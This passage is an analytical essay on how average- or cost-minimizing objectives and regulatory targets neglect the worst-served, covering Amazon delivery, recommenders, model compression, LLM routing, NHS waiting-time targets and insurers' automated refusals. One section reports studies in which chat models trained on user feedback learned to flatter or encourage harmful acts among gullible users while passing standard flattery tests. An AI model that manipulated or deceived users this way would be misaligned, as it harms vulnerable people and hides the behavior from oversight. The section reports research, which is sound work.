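Amazon has no duty to deliver to everyone at the same speed, so it can choose which neighborhoods get same-day delivery. In 2016 the Bloomberg journalists David Ingold and Spencer Soper compared those areas with census data. In several large cities, Amazon left out ZIP codes where most residents were Black. Amazon said it didn't consider race, and that it looked at where its Prime subscribers lived, how far they were from a warehouse and whether a carrier could reach them.

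A cost-minimizing objective would use those criteria, and they could produce a racial pattern without anyone intending one. In Boston, though, Amazon left out Roxbury while serving the neighborhoods around it, so distance can't have been the main reason, but low demand might have been. Amazon added Roxbury soon after the article appeared, which suggests that serving it was affordable.

The District of Columbia sued Amazon in December 2024 over two ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River, in a poorer and mostly Black part of the city. The complaint alleges that in June 2022 Amazon stopped using its own delivery vans there and relied on outside carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service. It says Amazon didn't tell its Prime members, who kept paying full price for their subscriptions. According to the District, 72% of Prime packages in the two ZIP codes arrived within two days in 2021, but only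 24% did in 2023, compared with 74% in the rest of the city.

Amazon answered that it had changed its routes and delivery times only to protect delivery drivers after targeted attacks. It denied deceiving anyone, saying that customers see an expected delivery date before they pay.

If that account is right, cost minimization doesn't explain the slower deliveries. The two ZIP codes are in a dense city where Amazon had been delivering quickly a year earlier, so neither distance nor density changed enough to explain such a drop. Records of attacks per delivery in those ZIP codes and in places where Amazon kept its vans would show whether the company applied the same safety standard everywhere. The lawsuit may not require those records, because it was brought under consumer protection law and depends largely on what Amazon told its customers. A court could find that Amazon misled customers without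 deciding whether it had a good reason to slow their deliveries.

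## Whether recommenders and other learned models neglect unusual users

Average-loss training minimizes average prediction error, so a music listener with unusual tastes risks being neglected rather than refused service, like the remote customer in the depot example. Unlike a depot, which can stand in only one place, a model can sometimes treat two people differently without making its predictions worse for either. Who gets hurt depends largely on how far the model can do this.

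### How averaging treats a rare taste

Suppose 98% of listeners want no jazz and 2% want nothing else. If the recommender has to play everyone the same share of jazz, θ, the average squared error is

0.98θ² + 0.02(1 − θ)²

The average error is lowest at θ = 0.02, so everyone gets 2% jazz. Jazz listeners then account for 98% of the remaining error, but raising θ to play them more jazz would increase the average error.

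A real recommender can learn different settings for different listeners. With one setting for each group, the average error reaches zero only when both groups get what they want, and improving one group's recommendations no longer worsens the other's. But training reaches the two targets at different speeds. Each training step moves a setting in proportion to how strongly that setting affects the average error (its gradient), and a setting that matters to only 2% of listeners barely affects the average. With a step size of 0.25, a single step roughly halves the majority setting's distance from its target, while the jazz listeners' setting takes 69 steps to get halfway to its target.

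A model trained to minimize average error neglects a rare taste when it is too small to treat that taste separately or when engineers stop training early, both of which save computing power.

Many recommenders also average over plays rather than people, so someone who plays 1,000 songs counts as much as 100 people who play ten each. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) examined public records of location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews, and found that the more active half of users supplied 75% to 80% of the interactions.

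However, active users can also have niche tastes. Liu and colleagues called users niche if the items they chose were less popular, on average, than the typical user's. Active niche users made up about a quarter of all users and supplied 38% to 45% of the interactions, so niche tastes did not belong mainly to people who rarely used the service. But each obscure item still had few examples for the model to learn from.

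### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favor items that are already popular. It can cost less-known musicians plays and income, but it harms a listener only if the recommendations are more popular than she would like. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, a paper written largely at Amazon Music, review ways to measure this. One is

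popularity lift = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of past choices) / average popularity of past choices

If a listener's past songs averaged 2,000 plays and her recommendations average 3,000, the lift is 0.5. A listener who plays only hits and is recommended equally popular songs has a lift of zero.

The lift can be zero even when the recommendations are a bad match. If a listener divides his time equally between hits with 10,000 plays and obscure songs with 100, recommending only songs with 5,050 plays would give a lift of zero, although none of them resemble what he plays. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compared the full distribution of popularity in a user's history with the distribution in the recommendations. They also adjusted trained recommenders' internal signals separately for each user, which brought the two distributions closer together while preserving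 the quality of the recommendations. This needed no retraining, so the models had probably already learned something about these preferences that their ordinary recommendations did not reflect.

*Leave No User Behind* (2021) notes that popularity bias alone doesn't establish which users get poor service. It cites earlier evidence that people with unusual musical tastes were likely to get the worst recommendations.

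### Quality for mainstream and unusual users

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, measured the gap in recommendation quality between typical and unusual users on film ratings, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews of CDs and vinyl. They divided users into five equal-sized groups by their average similarity to all other users. They trained recommenders on 70% of each user's choices and tested them on another 20%. The test score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the user chose appear near the top of the 20 recommendations.

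An ordinary recommender scored about half as well for the least mainstream fifth of users as for the most mainstream fifth on films and Yelp, and about 69% as well on CDs. The table also shows the results of giving unusual users more weight in training, and of Pan and colleagues' method of combining several specialized models with weights that changed during training.

| Data | Ordinary training: least and most mainstream fifth | More weight on unusual users | Specialized models |
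|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.235, 0.455 | 0.245, 0.453 | 0.275, 0.473 |
| Yelp | 0.069, 0.136 | 0.070, 0.133 | 0.077, 0.151 |
| CDs and vinyl | 0.110, 0.160 | 0.113, 0.153 | 0.139, 0.201 |

The similarity measure depends on how many items people have chosen as well as on their taste. It divides the number of items both people chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one person has rated 20 films and another has rated those 20 and 180 more, their similarity is 0.1, although they may have the same taste. Some of the "unusual" users may therefore have short histories, which would make them hard to predict under any objective.

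### Scarce data or the wrong objective

Suppose half the songs a man plays are jazz, and a music service estimates that share from a random sample of them. The typical error is 22 percentage points with five songs and about two points with 500. Changing the model's objective can't supply the missing information. If engineers give his five songs 100 times the usual weight, the model will fit those songs closely, including any patterns that arose by chance.

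Recommenders partly make up for a user's short history by using data from people with similar tastes. Fewer people share an unusual listener's tastes, so a recommender can lack useful data for him even if he plays music all day.

Researchers have to change either the amount of data or the objective while holding the other fixed to separate their effects. The results so far point to several causes.

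Pan and colleagues found that recommendations for the most mainstream users were best after about 60 passes through the data, while those for the least mainstream users kept improving until nearly 300. The scores came from choices the model had not trained on, so the later improvement was not just memorization. Training for longer changes neither the data nor the objective, so the data already held useful information about unusual users that a model stopped at 60 passes would have missed, and scarcity of data can't explain that part of the gap.

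Giving unusual users more weight, on the same data, raised their scores by only 2% to 4%. If the weights in the average were the main cause, the gain should have been larger, although a better weighting scheme might do more. The specialized models raised the scores of the least mainstream fifth by 13% to 27%, which suggests that sharing one model was a larger problem. But they also helped mainstream users, so the relative gap narrowed only on films. The least mainstream fifth still scored only 58% as high as the most mainstream fifth on films, 51% on Yelp and 69% on CDs.

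Liu and colleagues instead added data without changing the objective. They trained a recommender on a random fifth of users, added other users of a chosen type, and tested it on the original fifth each time. When they added active niche users, the share of niche users' held-out choices that the recommender found rose by up to 10%. In all three datasets, adding active niche users also helped users overall more than adding any other type. Each active user contributes more interactions, so the comparison partly reflects the amount of data. However, active mainstream users also contribute many interactions, and adding them helped users overall less.

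The researchers then gave active niche users more weight in training, which reduced popularity bias and in some cases improved performance for users as a whole. This is a problem for the form view, because if serving niche users better also improves the average on new data, a good average did not require neglecting them. Engineers had fitted the model to the average of past choices in a way that made it worse at predicting future choices than it could have been.

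A sharper test would be to remove part of mainstream users' histories, and some of the users who resemble them, until the model had as little data for learning their tastes as it has for unusual users. If the gap between the two groups disappeared after retraining, scarce data would be the likely cause. If it remained, the cause could be the training objective, or unusual tastes could be harder to predict even with plenty of data.

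### What compression removes

Companies often compress a trained model to make it cheaper to run, for example by pruning, which deletes some of the model's numbers. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reported that pruned image classifiers got worse on less frequent kinds of examples, even though pruning usually had little effect on overall accuracy.

More recent results for language models are mixed. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) tested four small models with the signals between their layers reduced to four bits each. At the best settings, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6% to 16%, and accuracy on factual questions answered from memory fell by 10% to 23%. The lost facts were mostly rare ones. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that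 none of the other three models knew as one that all three knew.

Each model lost 3 to 17 times as many correct answers as it gained. Luck alone should have produced more gains, but it could explain some of the losses, since a model might easily lose an answer it had only guessed.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu also replaced the quantization error with random noise of the same size, and the models lost the same kind of facts. Random noise doesn't minimize anything, so the compression objective can't explain why the models lost those facts in particular. The original training had probably left them weakly stored, either because they appeared rarely or because they counted for little in the average. The choice of measure still matters. Perplexity depends mainly on common patterns in text, so an engineer who looks only at perplexity will underestimate what users lose.

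Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the opposite pattern in three larger models compressed by 11 methods. On one set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the models kept a larger share of their correct answers about obscure subjects than of their correct answers overall. The difference was small with four-bit quantization. It was largest, at 23 to 40 percentage points, with a form of pruning that deletes a fixed share of every small group of the model's weights. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

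A compressed model can keep a larger share of its correct answers about obscure people than about famous ones and still be less accurate about obscure people. Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of questions about famous people and 20% of questions about obscure ones, and compression cuts these rates to 40% and 17%. The model has lost a fifth of its correct answers about famous people and only 15% of those about obscure people, but someone asking about an obscure person is still less likely to get a correct answer. Wu and colleagues found that compressed models remained most accurate on well-known subjects unless the models collapsed completely.

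The two studies also define rarity differently. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the popularity of their subjects, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu rated each question by how many other models could answer it. Model size may matter too. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of rare words in heavily quantized small models, found that models of about the size Wu and colleagues tested were robust.

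### Less common languages

Model size also seems to matter for languages. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) quantized models with fewer than four billion parameters to three bits, and their perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), changes in English scores ranged from a slight gain to a 5.4% loss, while a four-billion-parameter model scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba on a test where guessing would score about 10%.

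*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found that quantizing a model with 70 billion parameters did not harm other languages disproportionately, even though the quantization used English text to decide which weights mattered most. Using text in other languages didn't significantly help. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), by contrast, got the lowest perplexity with text in several languages, and found that one popular quantization method was more sensitive to the choice of text than another.

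So the danger is clearest when engineers compress a small model heavily. Thomas repaired some of the damage by adding a correction for each language, equal to 0.12% of the model's size. In languages with non-Latin scripts, this undid 70% to 83% of the damage to perplexity. It recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on a knowledge test, so perplexity again made the results look better than they were.

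### Sending questions to cheaper models

Companies can also save money by sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, warns that this could unintentionally give some groups worse answers if the questions that small models handle badly come disproportionately from speakers of underrepresented languages or people who write in nonstandard ways.

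Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested a router that passed the questions a small model was least confident about to a larger one. They tested three model families on questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed half of all questions to go to the larger model. In one setting, the share of questions passed on was 30 percentage points higher for the language with the highest share than for the one with the lowest.

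On average, though, the router put English speakers at a disadvantage. It forwarded 44% of English questions and 51% to 53% of questions in the other languages. Compared with giving every language the same quota, it lowered English accuracy by 1.35 points and raised accuracy in the others by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Accuracy in English was still at least nine points higher than in any other language. This router saved money while forwarding more questions in the languages the small models handled worst. Equal quotas would have made little difference to overall accuracy, which was statistically indistinguishable in seven of nine settings.

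A router that judges difficulty by length can instead send language learners' sentences to weaker models. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) compared 37,704 sentences by English learners with corrected versions. The router chose a weaker model for the learner's version than for the corrected one in 1,272 cases, and a stronger model in 474. Learners often leave out articles and prepositions, so their sentences are shorter and look simpler. The counting view explains this well, because the router uses length as a stand-in for difficulty.

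Koul also rewrote 279 factual questions in African American English and Indian English. For the questions that the router moved to a weaker model, accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the model originally chosen. Dialect made a much larger difference within the strongest model, which answered 60% of the standard questions correctly but only 52% of those in African American English and 48% of those in Indian English. Sending everyone to the most expensive model would therefore not have closed the gap. However, software rewrote the questions by rule, and real speakers might phrase them differently.

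### When a few users reward bad answers

Companies can also train chat models on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. Training then maximizes the average reward, and a small group of users can affect what the model learns through the responses they reward.

Suppose a share p of users give G more reward when a model tells them they are right regardless of the facts, and everyone else gives ℓ less. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, flattering everyone raises the average reward whenever

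ℓ < G · p/(1 − p)

If 2% of users like flattery, flattering everyone raises the average only if the other users dislike it less than 1/49 as much as the 2% like it. But if the model can recognize the 2%, it can flatter only them, which raises the average however small the group is, because nobody else is worse off.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chat model on ratings from simulated users. Another model played these users, who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chat model learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change. Mixing safety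 examples into the training did little to stop the behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

These few users are more like the insurer's most expensive patients than like the unusual listener, because the way the model treats them increases its reward in training. Scarce data doesn't explain the harm well, since the model caused it by accurately learning what these users would reward. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behavior but not how often it happens to real people.

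In a later study, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model on simulated users without showing it which ones wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users and tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault in a dispute. Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed. Each additional ten percentage points of validation-seeking users in training raised that figure by three to four points, while training with no such users left it unchanged.

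All users got the more flattering model. Its approval rose almost as much for blamed posters who explicitly asked for honesty (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points). The model still distinguished blameless posters from blamed ones as well as before, but it approved more readily. When training stated what each user wanted, the model mostly targeted its flattery at users who wanted it, siding with at least 96% of validation seekers whether or not they were at fault. So hiding users' traits from a model can prevent targeting but spread the harm to people who never rewarded flattery.

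Evidence from real conversations suggests that the incentive exists but may be weaker in practice. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat model. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. However, when the researchers picked replies using a preference model, the kind of scoring model companies use in training, harmful replies became neither much more nor much less common.

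*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) also found only a weak preference for agreement in three collections of human judgments. People preferred the more agreeable reply only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and in many cases the user was right. Personalization had a clearer effect. Placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models. A profile gives a model the kind of clue it would need to target someone, but the average increase doesn't show that vulnerable users bore most of it.

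## Whether minimum standards and targets protect the worst-served

Regulators usually let insurers and hospitals choose what to minimize, but restrict how they may do it. How well a restriction protects the worst-served depends on whether the insurer or hospital may exclude some people, and on what it can still cut without breaking the rule.

### Four kinds of constraint

A floor is a minimum that every case must receive. For example, Medicare Advantage plans must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers. A percentile target requires a stated share of cases to meet a standard, such as 95% of emergency patients leaving the department within four hours. An equality rule compares groups, and might require an insurer to refuse nursing home residents no more often than other members. A process rule governs how the operator reaches a decision without dictating the outcome, for instance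 by requiring a clinician to review every refusal.

Suppose a planner is choosing between two policies for 100 people. Under policy A, 95 people suffer a harm of 1 and five suffer a harm of 40. Under policy B, everyone suffers a harm of 4.

| Test | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 2.95 | 4 |
| Target: 95% suffer no more than 1 | Met | Missed |
| Floor: nobody suffers more than 10 | Broken | Met |
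| Equality: two groups have the same mean harm | Depends on who the five are | Met |
| Process: a clinician approves the policy | Possible | Possible |

Policy A has the lower mean and also meets the target, so adding the target doesn't help the five people. Relying on the target alone would be worse for them than relying on the mean. If their harm under policy A rose above 61 each, policy B would have the lower mean, but policy A would still meet the target even if their harm rose to 1,000.

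The equality rule can also miss the five worst-served people. If two of them belong to a group of 40 and three to a group of 60, both groups have the same mean harm, 2.95.

### Why a value-at-risk limit can enlarge the worst losses

Banks often limit their risks with a percentile target. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss exceeded with only a stated small probability. For a person picked at random from the 100, the 5% VaR is 1 under policy A and 4 under policy B. (Conditional value at risk, the average within the worst 5%, is 40 and 4.)

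Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor behaves under such a limit. He wants the highest expected utility from his wealth W at some future date, and he can buy insurance against any outcome. The limit requires him to finish with at least F, except with a small probability α:

P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

If α is 1, the limit has no effect. If α is 0, it becomes a floor.

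Suppose he has $1,000 and thinks there is a 90% chance of a good year, a 5% chance of a bad year and a 5% chance of a crash. Insurance that pays $1 in a bad year costs 6.25 cents. Insurance that pays $1 in a crash costs 10 cents, even though a crash is just as unlikely, because money is scarcer in a crash. Securing $1 in a good year costs 83.75 cents. He cares equally about every percentage change in his wealth. F is $900 and α is 5%. The table shows what he would choose to have at the end of the year.

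| Outcome | No limit | VaR limit | Limit on expected losses | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | $1,075 | $1,068 | $1,043 | $1,019 |
| Bad year | $800 | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Crash | $500 | $497 | $700 | $900 |

Without the VaR limit, he has a 10% chance of finishing below $900, so to meet it he must raise his wealth to $900 in one of the two poor outcomes. This costs $6.25 for the bad year and $40 for the crash. Either purchase satisfies the limit, which restricts how often he falls short but not by how much, so he buys the cheaper insurance, against the bad year. That leaves him slightly less money for everything else, so a crash hurts him more than it would have without the limit.

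Basak and Shapiro prove this for a continuous range of outcomes. The investor insures against intermediate losses and leaves the worst outcomes, which have a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. His wealth and taste for risk don't affect which outcomes he leaves uninsured, because the worst ones are always the most expensive to insure.

Their alternative limits the size of the expected loss, weighting each dollar of shortfall by the cost of insuring it. In the example, insuring a dollar against a crash costs 10 cents, so a $20 limit lets him fall $200 short in a crash. A floor protects him completely in a crash, but it costs him the most in a good year.

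The value-at-risk (VaR) limit harms the investor more by failing to protect him in a crash than by adding to his losses. In Basak and Shapiro's calculations, his worst losses were only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit, but in many realistic cases they were two to ten times as large as under a limit on expected losses.

The VaR limit can also encourage gambling. If the market has fallen and the investor is close to missing F, he may put more into shares than he otherwise would, in the hope of finishing above F. He never takes this extra risk under the limit on expected losses.

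The investor's good and bad years all happen to the same person, but a hospital under a percentile target divides its time among different patients, so those it leaves out don't benefit from the time it saves. The theorem doesn't cover hospitals, but the same reasoning suggests that a manager who is allowed to exempt 8% of patients will exempt the ones who are hardest to treat on time.

### England's 18-week target

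England's National Health Service (NHS) promises every patient the right to start non-emergency treatment within 18 weeks of a referral. This is formally a minimum standard, but the NHS judged hospitals by the percentage of patients who started treatment in time. According to the Nuffield Trust's *The growing problem of treatment waiting times* (2018), the targets were 90% of patients who needed admission to hospital and 95% of those who didn't.

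Hospitals counted a wait only when treatment began, so a patient who had already waited too long lowered a hospital's score only if the hospital treated her. Suppose a hospital can admit 100 patients in a month, and 30 people have already waited more than 18 weeks. If it treats all 30 and 70 people who are still on time, its score is 70% and it misses the 90% target. If it treats only ten of the 30, along with 90 people who are still on time, it meets the target. The other 20 don't appear in the score, and the hospital has the same reason to leave them waiting next month.

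Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, described the problem in a 2014 speech. The following June, the national medical director wrote that a hospital would "effectively receive a black mark" for treating anyone who had waited more than 18 weeks (Keogh 2015, *Making waiting time standards work for patients*). He recommended dropping both targets and keeping a third, introduced in 2012, which required 92% of patients still waiting at the end of each month to have waited no more than 18 weeks. NHS England's chief executive agreed (Iacobucci 2015, *Hospital treatment targets have been simplified*).

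Counting everyone on the list reverses the incentive. If 80 of 1,000 people are late, the hospital scores 92%. Treating one of the 80 raises the score to 92.1%, while treating someone who has waited only five weeks lowers it to just under 92%.

Keogh reported that the number of people waiting more than 18 weeks fell by almost 100,000 in the year after the NHS announced the new measure. When the NHS temporarily suspended the two older targets, hospitals treated record numbers of long-waiting patients. Both results are what one would expect if the old targets had been discouraging hospitals from treating long-waiting patients, but neither has a comparison group, and other efforts to cut waiting lists may have contributed to both.

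The new measure still gave hospitals little reason to treat the longest-waiting patients first. Treating a patient who was about to pass 18 weeks improved the month-end score as much as treating one who had waited 60 weeks. The measure also still exempted 8% of the list.

The improvement did not last. The Nuffield Trust found that the median wait rose by about a week and a half between March 2013 and March 2018, while the 92nd-percentile wait rose from 16.5 weeks to 22. In March 2018, 2,755 people had been waiting more than a year, the most since July 2012. Patients in the exempt share came disproportionately from plastic surgery, neurosurgery, heart and chest surgery, and orthopedics, the specialties furthest from the target.

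That fits the prediction that hospitals leave out the patients who are hardest to treat on time, but a shortage of surgeons and operating rooms would produce the same result. If every wait grew by the same percentage, the longest waits would also gain the most weeks. Counting patients differently could not have fixed the shortage, because demand had outgrown capacity.

### Bunching at 92%

*Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England* (Quinn, Bird and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that the target influenced hospitals. The study used monthly figures from January 2016 to September 2021 for the trusts that run England's general hospitals. If trusts were ignoring the target, the number of trusts at each score should change smoothly from 91% to 92% to 93%. Instead, a large group scored at or just above 92%, and the number of trusts dropped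 sharply beyond that. The evidence for this jump was strong from 2015–16 to 2019–20.

At first, trusts that missed the target could lose up to 2.5% of their healthcare income. The NHS formally ended the fines in 2017–18, but the bunching continued, so pressure from regulators may have been enough to sustain it. The bunching disappeared during the pandemic, when the typical trust's score fell to 64% and almost no trust could reach the target. A trust that far below the target has little to gain from a few extra on-time patients.

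Quinn and colleagues warn that trusts may have chosen patients to meet the target instead of by medical need, but their data don't show which patients trusts chose. A trust at 91% might run extra Saturday clinics until it reached 92% and then stop, which would hurt nobody. The bunching is good evidence that trusts aimed at 92%, but weaker evidence that anyone lost a place because of it.

The target is still in force. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*, reports that only about 65% of waits are now under 18 weeks. The Health Foundation, a think tank, expects that if recent trends continue, treating 92% of patients will take 35 weeks in 2029.

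### What a floor needs to work

A minimum standard applies to every case, so an operator can't meet it by neglecting the most expensive ones. It also gives each person a claim of her own. For example, a patient whose insurer refuses care that Medicare covers can appeal on that ground. If a waiting-time target covers only 92% of patients, however, a hospital that meets it can tell a patient who has waited a year that it has complied.

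A minimum standard protects the worst-served only if the operator can meet it. The British government declared zero tolerance of year-long waits, but the number of these waits rose because hospitals lacked the staff and money to prevent them.

Much of the protection from a minimum standard also depends on enforcement, as the coverage rule for Medicare Advantage shows. Federal inspectors found that insurers had broken the rule in some of the 2019 refusals they examined, which they could tell by checking the refusals against Medicare's rules. Medicare's manuals set no admission criteria for long-term care hospitals, so a patient who needs one can't easily prove that an insurer has failed to meet the minimum standard.

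Floors also make other people worse off. In the depot example, guaranteeing that nobody lived more than 70 kilometers away put the other nine customers 30 kilometers from the depot. How high to set a floor therefore depends on how badly the worst-served person needs the improvement and how much others would lose. Even a floor set too low has some value because it limits how much harm an operator can impose on one person, but it wouldn't help the five people in policy A if it allowed a harm of 50.

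Universal service duties guarantee a minimum level of access. The US Postal Service can't stop serving a remote address, but it can deliver mail there more slowly. Such a duty protects people mainly on the points it specifies, so a useful duty has to cover speed and price as well as access.

### Equality by making others worse off

An operator can satisfy an equality rule by raising the worse-off group or by lowering the better-off one. Philosophers call the second option levelling down.

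In the inspector general's data, Medicare Advantage insurers refused skilled nursing at a rate of 40% for nursing home residents and 11% for everyone else. Suppose a regulator required the two rates to be equal. An insurer could comply by refusing 11% of both groups, 40% of both, or any other share. Since each approval usually costs the insurer money, the cheapest way to comply is to refuse more of the people it used to approve. Refusing 40% of both groups would leave everyone else worse off without helping nursing home residents.

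Something like this could go unnoticed in real data. After California's switch to Medicaid managed care, a regulator who tracked only the gap between Black and Hispanic infants would have missed that both groups tended to do worse. In Texas, by contrast, the gap showed harm that the overall death rate would have hidden. Gaps between groups are therefore useful warnings, but regulators who order a gap closed should also require that nobody's care get worse.

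Equality rules can also equalize the wrong thing. With the language-model router that Hossen and colleagues tested, giving every language equal access to the larger model would have helped English speakers, who already got the most accurate answers, and left speakers of every other language slightly worse off.

A recommender's operator has less reason to level down, because making predictions worse for mainstream listeners saves it no money and may drive them away. The risk of leveling down is greatest where treating people well costs the operator money, as in insurance.

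### Rules about who makes the decision

Most American limits on automated refusals are process rules. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances. Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the decision, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*.

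UnitedHealthcare said its practices were already consistent with the rule because medical staff made every final decision to refuse care. If so, the rule may have changed little there. One member, 76-year-old Judith Sullivan, had lost her nursing home coverage the previous March, when she could walk only a few feet with help. The denial letter said the plan's medical director had reviewed her case, but it didn't mention the surgical wound that needed daily dressing or the stairs at her front door. She stayed in the nursing home another 18 days, at a cost of $10,406, and lost three rounds of appeals.

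There is no good study of the rule's effect. The figures from before and after it are not encouraging, though they come from different investigations and cover different periods. Between 2022 and June 2024, the refusal rate for long-term care hospitals fell by about 13 percentage points at UnitedHealthcare but rose by about 11 points at Humana and by seven or eight at CVS, which owns Aetna. If clinicians' review had strongly restrained refusals, all three rates would probably have fallen.

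An insurer can follow a rule that doctors must review medical refusals in form only. Many states already had such a rule when Cigna's doctors were signing refusals in batches. ProPublica found that one doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Maryland's insurance regulator said a doctor who merely approved the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law.

Ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, according to former executives, so paying small claims was cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the batch system. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a doctor had needed to open every file, those refusals would have lost money.

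A strictly enforced review requirement would therefore protect people with small claims simply by making refusals expensive, but it would do much less for the most expensive patients. A review that costs a few hundred dollars is enough to deter an insurer from refusing a $135 test, but it makes little difference when refusing a long-term care hospital saves $27,000. The review helps that patient only if the clinician is willing and able to overrule the insurer's first choice.

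Cigna disputes that its system was unfair and says it automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews this way. Cigna (2023) also says the software is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. If a court accepted that description, a law that applied only to AI might not cover the system.

### State laws on automated refusals

California acted early with *SB 1120* (2024). According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill requires software to use patient-specific information and not to replace the clinician's decision. Four more states restricted AI refusals in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) lists six laws that states passed in 2026.

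| State | Takes effect | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | June 2026 | Insurers report refusals each quarter by type of service, and whether they used AI or other software |
| Indiana | July 2026 | Insurers can't use AI alone to move a claim to a cheaper billing code |
| Alabama | October 2026 | Insurers base AI-assisted decisions on the patient's own history and certify compliance every year |
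| Utah | January 2027 | Insurers disclose AI use, and clinicians make refusals on their own judgment |
| Georgia | January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves each refusal |
| Washington | Signed March 2026 | Only qualified professionals refuse requests, and insurers report refusals made with AI |

It is too early to know whether these laws will reduce wrongful refusals. Maryland's law may provide the most useful evidence, because a regulator will be able to see whether refusals are rising for a particular kind of care. The figures would be more useful if they also included the size of each claim and what happened to the patient.

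Many workers will get no protection from these laws. Most people with employer insurance belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains. The federal requirement for a "full and fair" review does apply to them, but the Labor Department hasn't said what that means when an insurer uses AI. The department did sue one large claims administrator for refusing claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical need. The settlement set up a fund to compensate the patients, which is better evidence of enforcement than exists for most process rules. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome.

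Voluntary promises are weaker. Sausser and Rayasam (2026) report in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that dozens of insurers pledged in 2025 to improve prior authorization, but some declined to sign an update a year later.

### Pressure on what nobody measures

When a rule blocks one way of saving money or time, operators may turn to others. English ambulance services had to reach the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Keogh wrote that dispatchers, in their haste to meet the target, classified many non-urgent calls as urgent. Ambulances sent out unnecessarily were then unavailable for people whose lives were in danger. In a pilot in the South West, staff could take up to two more minutes to assess a call before assigning it a category. They resolved more calls by telephone, which left more ambulances free.

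The four-hour emergency target had a different flaw. Suppose a hospital sees 60 minor cases and 40 complex ones, and deals with all the minor cases and 35 of the complex ones on time. It scores 95% and passes. If local doctors then take over 30 of the minor cases, the hospital's score falls to 93% and it fails, although no patient has waited any longer. Keogh worried that the target could therefore penalize hospitals in places with good community care.

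Sometimes a target shifts delay to other patients. English hospitals had to offer people with suspected cancer a specialist appointment within two weeks. In interviews for *Rapid diagnostic pathways for suspected colorectal cancer*, clinicians said that making room for these patients delayed others by months, including people with inflammatory bowel disease. Interviews can't establish how long the delays were or whether they outweighed the benefit of finding cancers sooner. But the cancer target's own statistics wouldn't show these delays.

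Insurers can make patients wait too. A rule that a clinician must sign each refusal doesn't limit how long the patient waits for the signature. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have complained of errors and delays in Medicare's WISeR pilot, which has such a rule.

An insurer might also change the stated reason for a refusal. KFF notes that most state laws on AI cover decisions about whether care is medically necessary, but may not cover decisions that a plan excludes the care. A regulator who counted only refusals based on medical necessity could see the number fall while just as many patients went without treatment.

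## Whether objectives that weight the worst outcomes protect people

Under floors and targets, an operator still minimizes the same total, within limits. Regulators or engineers could instead change the objective so that the worst outcomes count for more. Whether that protects anyone depends on whose outcomes the operator ranks and whether the people who need protecting are at the bottom of the ranking.

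### The average of the worst cases

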